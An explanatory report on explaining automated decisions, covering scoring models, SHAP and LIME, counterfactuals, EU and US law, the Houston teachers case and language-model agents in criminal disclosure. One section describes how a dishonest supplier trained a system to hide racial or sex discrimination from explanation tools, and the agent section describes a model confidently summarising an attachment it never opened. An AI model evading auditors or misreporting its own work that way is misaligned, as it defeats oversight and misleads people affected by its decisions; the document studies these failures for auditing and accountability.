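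Another readable form is a scoring system, which adds or subtracts a whole number of points for each of a few facts. One that Rudin describes adds a point for people aged 18 to 24 on release, subtracts one for people aged 40 or over, and adds up to three for previous arrests. A 22-year-old with no previous arrests scores 1, which means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, while a 45-year-old with none scores −1, which means an 11.9% risk. A defence lawyer can see that the whole difference comes from age, and can argue that it shouldn't.

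The explanation for a single decision can be short even when the model has many rules. A lender might have several hundred grounds for refusing a loan, one of which is a recent missed payment combined with a high share of late accounts. An applicant refused on that ground doesn't need to see the others.

### Sharing out a score

People who use a model that is too complicated to read often try attribution, which divides the output among the inputs. Suppose the housing-benefit office now scores claims from 0 to 100 and refers those that score 50 or more. One claim has an income gap, meaning that payroll records show more income than the claimant declared, and a recent change of address. The office runs the model on the claim with and without each feature:

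| | No address change | Address change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No income gap | 10 | 20 |
| Income gap | 30 | 60 |

The income gap alone adds 20 points to the baseline of 10, and the address change alone adds 10. Together they add 50, so 20 points come from the combination and don't obviously belong to either feature.

Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide such gains in 1953, for players who cooperate in a game. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

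*φ*(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. *n* is the number of features, |*S*| is the number in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The second bracket is what feature *i* adds to the set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, each comes first in half of the orders:

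income gap: ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30

address change: ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 30) = 20

The baseline of 10, the 30 and the 20 add up to the score of 60. In effect, the formula splits the 20 shared points equally.

With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so SHAP, the most popular software for this method, often estimates the values from a sample. LIME, its main rival, makes many altered copies of the claim, runs the model *f* on each, and fits a simple formula *g* that minimises

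Σ *π*(*x*′) [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *x*′ is an altered copy, *π* gives more weight to copies that resemble the original claim, and *Ω* is a penalty for using many features. The weights in *g* are the explanation. Because LIME alters the copies at random, it can give a different explanation each time it runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

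An attribution also depends on what the claim is compared with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. Suppose the office is in a student town and compares the claim with local claims. None of these has an income gap, but half have a recent address change. The baseline becomes 15, the average of 10 and 20, and the score for the income gap alone becomes 45, the average of 30 and 60. The same formula now gives the income gap 35 points and the address change only 10, even though the model and the claim are unchanged.

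### The nearest claim with a different result

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. To find one, a program looks for the altered claim *x*′ that is closest to the real claim *x* and falls below the threshold:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) < 50

The function *d* measures the distance between the two claims. Programs often replace the strict condition with a penalty and minimise *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′), where *y* is the target score. They increase *λ* until the altered claim's score is close enough to *y*.

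The claim above would score 30 without the address change and 20 without the income gap. Removing either one is enough to prevent a referral, even though the income gap added 30 points and the address change added 20. If *d* counts the number of changes, the two altered claims are equally close to the original.

Rudin argues that the person should get the counterfactual that is easiest for her to act on. An institution seldom knows which one that is, and it may change as she tries to act on it. For example, the claimant can't undo a house move, but she may be able to show that the income gap is her employer's mistake.

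Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered claim. But a true counterfactual can leave out something important. If the model also added 15 points for being a foreign national, a foreign claimant might correctly learn that she would not have been referred if she had not moved, but never learn that her nationality raised her score.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

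Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and what actually produced the output, however convincing the explanation sounds. Rudin illustrates the difference with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted its own formula to COMPAS results, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only facts that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. In that case ProPublica's formula would predict the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them. (COMPAS could still treat Black defendants worse in effect.)

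Checking faithfulness is difficult because nobody has the correct explanation of a complicated model to compare with. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of about 300 papers on new explanation methods, a third of which evaluated explanations only anecdotally. Some researchers ask people which features ought to matter and count the matches. This rewards plausible explanations, even if the model used something else. Others alter the supposedly important features and measure how much the output changes. But SHAP and LIME work in much the same way, so a tester can choose alterations that give either tool a perfect score.

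Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE. It takes the features ranked highest in an explanation, finds real cases with similar values for those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained. If they don't, the explanation probably has the wrong features ranked highest.

### Hiding a biased model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest supplier could hide a model's discrimination from these tools. LIME and SHAP run the model on invented cases, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers built models that decided purely by race or sex, and trained a second program to recognise invented cases. The combined system discriminated on real cases but used a harmless feature on invented ones.

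The experiments used data on 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, with a tenth of each set kept back for testing. The middle columns show how often the harmless feature replaced race or sex as the most important feature.

| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions that still matched the biased model in the SHAP attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
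| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The systems built to fool LIME matched the biased model's decisions every time. SHAP was harder to fool because the attack had to give up some of the discrimination it was meant to hide. When the attack used two harmless features instead of one, it displaced race in SHAP's explanations for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities.

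Tools like LIME and SHAP are still vulnerable to such attacks, and *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes them ill-suited to auditing models that the auditor can't inspect. It also tested both tools on one case in which a particular feature didn't help to predict the model's output and another in which a feature did, and neither tool got both right. Defences have improved, though. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the attack on the defendants' data and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias substantially better. AXE detected every manipulated explanation in its creators' experiments. *Rule of Thumb* proposes an explanation method that never runs the model on invented cases, so this attack doesn't work on it.

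AXE and the *Rule of Thumb* method both give credit to any feature that helps to predict the output. If a model ignores race but uses postcode, race may still rank high. That could alert an auditor to discrimination, but it is a poor guide to how the model works. Rudin made the same complaint about ProPublica. An office that trains its own model has little reason to fool itself, so these attacks matter most when a supplier lets the buyer query a model but not inspect it.

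### Tools that disagree

Explanations can also conflict even when nobody has manipulated them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often seen different explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

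The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data about the Florida defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored patches of each image, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Two methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

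Sarpong and Commey trace many of these conflicts to different assumptions, such as the two baselines for the housing-benefit claim. If they are correct, asking which tool is right makes little sense until someone has decided what to compare the claim with. They propose a ten-item checklist so that people who publish attributions also publish the assumptions behind them.

Agreeing on one tool and one baseline doesn't remove all the instability. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) examined how retraining a model on the same data with a different random starting point affects its feature importance rankings. The rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. The cause is correlated features. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely on income and the next on the ratio. They proved that when features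 are correlated in this way, no ranking of every feature can be both faithful to the model and stable under retraining. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

The proposed remedy is to average each feature's attributions across at least 25 models and report ties between features that can't be separated. This reduces reversals to under 1% and suits an auditor who wants to know which facts matter in general. It suits a refused applicant less well, because only one of those models scored her, and a faithful explanation has to describe that one. She might reasonably ask why the lender chose that model over the others.

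### What an attribution cannot tell anyone

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive attribution can be worthless as evidence that reducing the feature would reduce the score, although people often read it that way. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate contributions from each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution.

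Suppose a model uses only rent, and gives a score of 10 to a typical rent of £100 and 60 to a claimant's rent of £150. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the two scores, so the attribution to rent is +50. But the model's scores might peak at £140, so that a slightly lower rent would increase her score to 70. Another model could give the same two scores but rise steadily between them, so that a slightly lower rent would reduce her score. The attribution would still be +50.

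For flexible models such as neural networks, the theorem states that anyone who relies only on these attributions to test how the model behaves near a case faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the worst-case probability of ruling it out in a model that lacks it. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

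A worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions do identify the effect of each feature, and its proof doesn't cover features with only two values, like those in the housing-benefit example. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both.

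None of the 2025 and 2026 work overturns the result, but Bilodeau and colleagues suggest getting around it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs and observing how its output changes. For ten features and a model whose output changes smoothly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms. That many runs is cheap for a benefit office with its own model but expensive for a company that pays a supplier for each one. Even at their default settings, SHAP needs 500 runs for a single explanation and LIME needs 5,000, according to *Rule of Thumb*.

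### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin concludes that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes, by which she means models that are too complicated to understand or that their owners keep secret. She argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, the institution could use the explanation instead. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and an official cannot tell which ones are wrong. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation it uses.

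Officials also need to combine a score with facts the model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and adjust for it.

Complicated models also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about a defendant. If staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or 73%, and a single error can change a bail decision. When a second model is used to explain a black box, engineers have to investigate both if something goes wrong. The company that sells the black box profits from its secrecy and isn't harmed when an error adds months to a defendant's time in prison.

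Rudin denies that black boxes are generally more accurate, which might otherwise justify these drawbacks. The Florida rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of both kinds of error. She expects such results in general because limited data usually permit many different models that predict about equally well, which researchers call a Rashomon set. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include a model that people can read. An institution has to search for such a model, which may take effort, before it can claim that none exists.

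Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing, expertise and time to build, but argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Her argument is convincing for a system that makes a million decisions a year.

Her answer to the worry that people will game a published model is weaker. She says a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that people who raise their credit scores become better borrowers. That doesn't work for fraud detection, where a fraudster who learns that address changes add points can hide a move without becoming honest. But a readable model doesn't have to be public, and the office could show it only to investigators and auditors.

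### Accuracy by type of data

Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as incomes, ages and previous convictions. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Her team gained far more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between interpretable and black-box models. For medical records, she cites studies in which logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, did as well as deep neural networks.

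Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and all of it dates from 2019 or earlier. She argues that published comparisons tend to exaggerate the advantage of complex models, because journals prefer large gains and researchers put less effort into tuning the simple models. Krishna and colleagues take the more common view that complex models are often more accurate.

Rudin agrees that deep learning has a large advantage for images and sound, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. Her colleagues have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical examples, such as a particular sparrow's head or throat. These networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on, but harder to train. They show which examples they matched, but a reader still can't follow how they calculated the similarity.

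Free text is harder to assess. *Rule of Thumb* describes employers using language models to sort CVs without any labelled examples. In those cases, nobody has measured the accuracy that an interpretable model would have to match.

The housing-benefit office's risk model uses a table of facts, so the office has good reason to try an interpretable model first. Rudin proposes that regulators forbid a black box in some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This would be easier to enforce, and it would give the office a figure for the accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model.

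## Reasons for the person affected

Suppose the housing-benefit office switches to a risk model that anyone can read, and a claimant learns that her recent change of address added 10 points to her score. She now knows a cause of her score, but no rule reduces benefit for people who move house. The model adds the 10 points only because past claims with a recent move contained more errors.

An institution owes the person affected a reason that connects the facts of her case to a rule that permits the decision. For example, a benefits office could tell a claimant, "You have savings of £16,400, and we cannot pay anyone with more than £16,000." She can challenge this by disputing the savings figure or the office's reading of the rule. If the law lets the office choose claims for checking by risk, her risk score can be a reason to check her claim, but not to cut her award.

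When a rules engine follows the law, the rule that produces a decision normally also justifies it. With a statistical model, the cause of a decision and the reason that justifies it often differ. They can also differ when an institution gives a respectable reason that it didn't act on. In ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), an American bank had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with enough income, because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The answer was no, because that wasn't the actual reason. It would also have misled the applicant, who might have looked for better-paid work without settling the bank's doubt.

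### Understanding, contesting and doing better next time

People use the reasons for a decision to understand it, contest it, or get a different result next time. One explanation rarely serves all of these goals. Leue and colleagues include the goal in their definition of an explanation, along with the audience and the context.

Suppose the office refuses a claim because the file shows savings of £16,400. That total includes a £900 back payment of disability benefit, which the office must ignore under its rules. The correct figure is £15,500, so the refusal is wrong.

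| Use | What the claimant needs | In this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | The rule and the main fact | Savings above £16,000 rule out an award |
| Contesting | Every fact that counted, its source, what the office deducted, and how to object | The balances that make up £16,400, and a deduction of £0 for back payments |
| Doing better next time | A change she can make that would alter the result | Savings £400 lower would bring her within the limit |

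She could understand the refusal fully and still miss the mistake. The advice about £400 is true but could hurt her, because benefit schemes often still count savings that people spend in order to qualify. Only the details for contesting the decision would lead her to the £900.

### European law on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that software makes alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on who must provide this information and how much they must provide.

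In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. Otherwise only the lender would have to explain the decision, and it didn't have the information that the agency held.

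The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with how much of an automated decision to explain to the person affected. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court said she needed her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To check these, the expert said, she also needed a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule over a year.

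The CJEU reasoned that people can't properly exercise their GDPR right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. The customer was therefore entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex the calculation. The explanation also had to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The agency had to explain why the result it used differed from the one it sent her.

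"Actually applied" in effect requires a faithful explanation. But the Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. This may not serve the purpose the Court had identified, because a true counterfactual can omit the factor she would want to contest. She has a separate right to see her data and check that it is correct, which helps her find errors in the data but not in the calculation.

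Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled this out. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides what the person may see. A company therefore cannot refuse access just by claiming secrecy, but the person has to start a dispute before the regulator or a court will review the claim.

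Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers many decisions that the GDPR right misses, because it applies even if a human makes the final decision. It covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses. If a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. "Main elements of the decision" comes closer to a reason than the GDPR's "logic involved", since it includes the human decision-maker's part. But Article 86 doesn't require that the person be able to check the explanation.

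### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the Act's 1976 amendments, which said that applicants should be told, for example, that they were refused because they had recently changed jobs, and not just that they didn't meet the lender's standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now issues the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. A lender normally has 30 days to send a refused applicant an adverse-action notice, which must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them.

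The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored, and that the lender can't omit a principal reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender uses both a score and an official's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a law firm's summary, says that a lender also can't simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score.

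The reasons a lender must give for refusing a loan are closer to causes than to justifications. If the age of an applicant's car was a main cause of her low score, the lender must say so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the car's age affected the score. This is partly because lenders usually have no duty to lend, so they can't cite a rule of entitlement as a benefit office can.

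Even choosing the principal reasons requires a comparison. The commentary accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 60 to pass:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 22 | 25 | 40 |
| Length of residence | 4 | 12 | 13 |
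| Income | 14 | 23 | 27 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 80 |

Compared with applicants who only just passed, she falls furthest behind on income (9 points) and residence (8). Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on payment history (18) and income (13). A lender that gives two reasons could lawfully send either pair. The first pair is more useful if she applies again, because it shows how she differs from people who narrowly succeeded.

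CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give accurate and specific reasons, and couldn't use the technology's complexity as an excuse. The regulator withdrew it in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, through CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). One of these was a 2023 circular on the proper use of the regulator's sample notices, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). NCLC, a consumer law centre, observes that the CFPB did not question the content of the guidance. Lenders must still give reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require them to.

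The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes. None of them affects adverse-action notices, but one removes the "effects test", under which a policy that looked neutral could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* reports that advocacy organisations have sued to overturn the amendments. For now, a refused applicant still receives the lender's reasons but may find it harder to argue that one of them is discriminatory.

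The CFPB's sample notice tells applicants how to get a free copy of their credit report and dispute errors in it. It also says that the reporting agency "played no part in our decision" and can't supply specific reasons. After *SCHUFA*, a European agency whose score largely determined a lender's decision could not claim to have played no part in it.

Colorado adopted detailed rules under its own act in November 2026, as National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports. Lenders can use their federal notices to meet the state's disclosure duty if the notices also contain what Colorado requires. A company that refuses a human review because it would be commercially unreasonable needs specific evidence of that. A federal court has temporarily restricted enforcement of the act.

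### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district began using a secret algorithm to assess its teachers in the 2011–12 school year. The software company SAS compared the growth in each teacher's students' test scores with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers whose result was below −2 fell into the lowest of five categories. With a standard error of 2 points, a teacher 4.02 points below the state average would get −2.01 and fall into that category, but a teacher 3.98 points below would get −1.99 and avoid it. An expert for the teachers said there was no meaningful difference between those results.

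Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal in Houston's school district from 2012 to 2014. The district also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017).

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes what the teachers could and couldn't check. They received a general description of the method, instructions for reading their reports, and a list of their students. SAS kept its code secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district didn't audit the scores. Even the teachers' expert, who had much more access, couldn't reproduce the scores. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis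 for everyone and other teachers' results might change.

Under the US Constitution, a public employee facing dismissal must be told the cause in enough detail to show any error. The Houston court relied on a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. An appeal court had held that describing the laboratory's methods could not replace a chance to test the samples, and the Houston court applied the same reasoning to the scores. It did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets, but said that when a public body bases such decisions on algorithms too secret for due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

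The teachers lost their other arguments, including a claim that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. One of their own experts accepted that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. A score that is informative enough for a government to use can therefore still be too secret to justify a dismissal.

The court refused the district's request to dismiss the due process claim without a trial, and the parties settled before a final verdict. The district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel to advise on appraisals and pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union.

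A teacher at −2.01 could learn from a counterfactual that slightly better test results would have moved her up a category, and still not know whether SAS had used the right students' results. Her expert would need more, including the kind of formula that the CJEU considered too complicated to count as an explanation. An institution should therefore give the person a short explanation and enough detail for her expert to check it. If secrecy rules out giving that detail, the Houston court's remedy protects her better than a summary does.

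### Writing a requirement that someone can test

"The system shall give clear explanations of its decisions" is a poor requirement, because almost any letter could be said to meet it. The housing-benefit office could specify its refusal letters like this:

| Part | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Who needs it | The claimant, reading without an adviser |
| When | On the day of the refusal |
| Form | A letter of one page, in plain English |
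| Level of detail | The rule; each fact that counted and its source; any deductions; how to object, and by when |
| Test of accuracy | Outsiders compare 300 random letters with the decision records, and every fact matches |
| Test of use | Of 50 past claimants given a letter with a planted error and papers that reveal it, at least 40 find the error and say how to object |

The test of use is hard to pass by luck. If only 60% of past claimants could do the task, the chance of 40 or more out of 50 succeeding would be about one in 450. Asking claimants whether the letter seemed clear would be easier, but they would also rate a well-written letter as clear if it contained a false figure.

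Obaidi and colleagues developed a guideline for writing such requirements. They collected 24 desirable properties from published work and compared them with interviews with three developers. They then narrowed the list to 21 and asked 20 practitioners to rate them. The final guideline has ten properties: a requirement should be unambiguous, clear, understandable, verifiable, readable, structured, objective and complete, define its terms, and cover one thing at a time. The office should split its table into several requirements to meet the last of these. Correctness ranked among the most important properties, but the researchers left it out because nobody can judge it from the wording alone.

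They then built a tool that uses a language model to draft requirements and check them against the guideline. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and three with the tool. With the tool, the average time fell 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Eighteen developers compared the results and found no significant difference in quality or ease of implementation.

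Practice may explain part of the time saving, since all participants wrote by hand first. They also followed the guideline when they wrote by hand, so the experiment tested the tool and can't show whether the guideline improves requirements. One of the tool's weakest drafts called for in-app explanations to make a mathematics app easier to understand, but didn't specify which parts were confusing or how to tell whether the explanations worked. The study didn't measure whether the people who receive an explanation can use it.

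### Two versions of a refusal letter

The office could send the claimant with the £900 back payment this letter:

> Thank you for your application. Our system has carefully assessed your circumstances using a range of information, including your finances. Unfortunately, you do not meet the eligibility criteria. If you are unhappy with this outcome, you may request a review.

The letter is polite and may be entirely true. But the claimant can't tell which criterion she failed, so she would have to send evidence about everything or guess. A better version would be:

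> We have refused your housing benefit claim of 5 May 2026 because we cannot pay anyone who has savings of more than £16,000. Your rent and income did not affect this decision. We counted £14,100 in your current account and £2,300 in your savings account, a total of £16,400. These figures come from the bank statements you sent us, dated 30 April. We should not count back payments of disability benefit from the past year, but we deducted nothing for these because we have no record of any. If any of this is wrong, you can phone or write to us by 19 June, and an official who did not work on your claim will check it. We would like a copy of any proof you have, but you can object without it.

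The sentence about the £0 deduction is the most useful in the letter. The bank statements are correct, so a letter that listed only the balances would give the claimant nothing to dispute. She needs to know about an exception that the office did not apply. The office can't list every exception in every letter, but it can include those that would reverse the refusal and may be missing from its records. The letter's last sentence saves her from collecting evidence about her rent.

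The office can write this letter automatically because its rules engine applies a legal rule to recorded facts. It would struggle to write an equally good letter for a decision based on the risk score. If it can't name a rule that connects the score to a refusal, it shouldn't use the score to refuse the claim.

### Whether explanations help people to contest decisions

There is little direct evidence that explanations help people overturn wrong decisions. Most experiments measure what people think of a decision. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about imaginary loan decisions, so the study could not test whether explanations help people overturn real refusals. Explanations made participants more likely to feel fairly informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer.

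The main objection to explanations is that they can placate people who ought to complain. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students on an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got lower grades than they expected trusted the process less, but not if they had received a short explanation of how it worked. Adding the raw grades and the details of the adjustment reduced their trust again. The short explanation had this effect whether or not a student's grade was right, so an institution could choose it merely to reduce complaints.

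People sometimes accept a reason that gives them no information. In a well-known 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, a researcher asked people queuing for a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said only that she had to make copies. When she had 20 pages, 24% agreed if she gave no reason or said only that she had to make copies, and 42% if she said she was in a rush. People seem to examine a reason more closely when more is at stake, so someone refused a benefit may read the explanation carefully. That only helps if the letter contains enough information to reveal a mistake. The Houston teachers had a great deal at stake, but they could not have found a wrong score by reading the district's material carefully.

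How easy it is to reply probably matters as well, as HMRC's experience with telephone checks of child benefit claimants suggests.

The housing-benefit office could test whether its new letter informs people or just placates them. It could randomly assign 2,000 refused claimants to get the old letter or the new one, 1,000 each, and have officials recheck every refusal. Suppose 50 refusals in each group turn out to be wrong. If 10 of those 50 claimants objected after the old letter and 30 of 50 after the new one, the new letter is helping people find mistakes. The total number of objections would be a much worse measure, because it can fall either when claimants understand that a refusal is correct or when the letter persuades them to accept a wrong one.

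## Language models and agents in the decision path

The housing-benefit office can list the balances behind a refusal because its rules engine adds them up the same way every time. A language model isn't guaranteed to process the same case the same way every time, but institutions want to use language models on material that a rules engine can't handle.

One example is disclosure in criminal cases. Prosecutors in England and Wales have to review the material that investigators collect and disclose anything that could reasonably weaken their case or help the defence. The government plans to modernise this process, and a legal commentary on Mondaq discusses what will happen if AI sorts the material, using a hypothetical fraud case with five million documents. A tool instructed to find evidence that people knew about the fraud may pick out words like "scheme" and "fake" but pass over an ordinary-looking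 email that helps the defendant, and perhaps no lawyer will read it.

### Why the results are harder to pin down

A language model generates text one piece at a time, usually with some randomness in its choice of each piece, so it may select an email in one run and reject it in the next. Suppose that 2,000 of the five million documents would help the defence, and that the tool has a 90% chance of finding each one. A single run would miss about 200. If the mistakes were independent, two runs would differ on about 360 of the 2,000, and keeping everything that either run selected would reduce the misses to about 20. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. For example, if the instructions don't mention deliveries, the tool will probably miss the same delivery emails each time.

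Lawyers could check a random sample of the rejected documents, but the helpful ones are rare. With only 200 helpful documents among nearly five million, a sample of 3,000 would have an almost 90% chance of missing them all.

The supplier may also replace the model partway through the review. Two different models will then have sorted the documents under the same product name, and the prosecution may not know which model sorted which documents.

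An agent's answer also depends on what it retrieves and what its tools return. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) explains that institutions need to assess retrieval separately from the model's generated text. Otherwise they can't tell whether a poor answer came from a search that missed the right page or a model that misread it. Checking only the final answer can also miss an unsafe action the agent took to reach a correct result.

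Finally, a language model can produce fluent text even when an earlier step has failed. A conventional program that can't open an attachment usually stops or reports an error, but a language model may process the error message like any other text and write a confident summary anyway. This failure is especially hard to notice because the summary looks like all the others.

### What the trace has to contain

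Suppose prosecutors accuse a company director of paying a supplier that didn't exist. The tool rejects an email in the collection that says, "Three pallets short again, see attached." The attachment is a signed delivery note, which supports the director's claim that the supplier was real.

| Contents of the trace | Question answered | Entry for this email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt, including standing instructions | What did people ask for? | Find documents that show knowledge of the fraud |
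| Retrieved text | What did the model read? | The email and two earlier messages |
| Model version and settings | What produced the answer? | Exact version; level of randomness |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent try to do, and what came back? | Open attachment: failed, unsupported file type |
| Output | What did the model conclude? | "Routine query with a standard delivery note. Not relevant." |
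| Approvals | Who accepted this, and what had they seen? | Disclosure officer 6 accepted a batch of 400 without opening them |

The trace shows that the model described an attachment it had never read, and that the prompt was limited to evidence of guilt. To find out which problem mattered more, a defence expert could run the original case 20 times, then another 20 times with the attachment in a readable format. A single rerun is enough for a rules engine, but it could mislead here because the model's output can vary between runs. If the tool selects the email once in the first set and 18 times in the second, the failed attachment was probably the main cause.

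Once the supplier retires that model version, nobody can do these reruns, and the trace is the only evidence of how the tool behaved.

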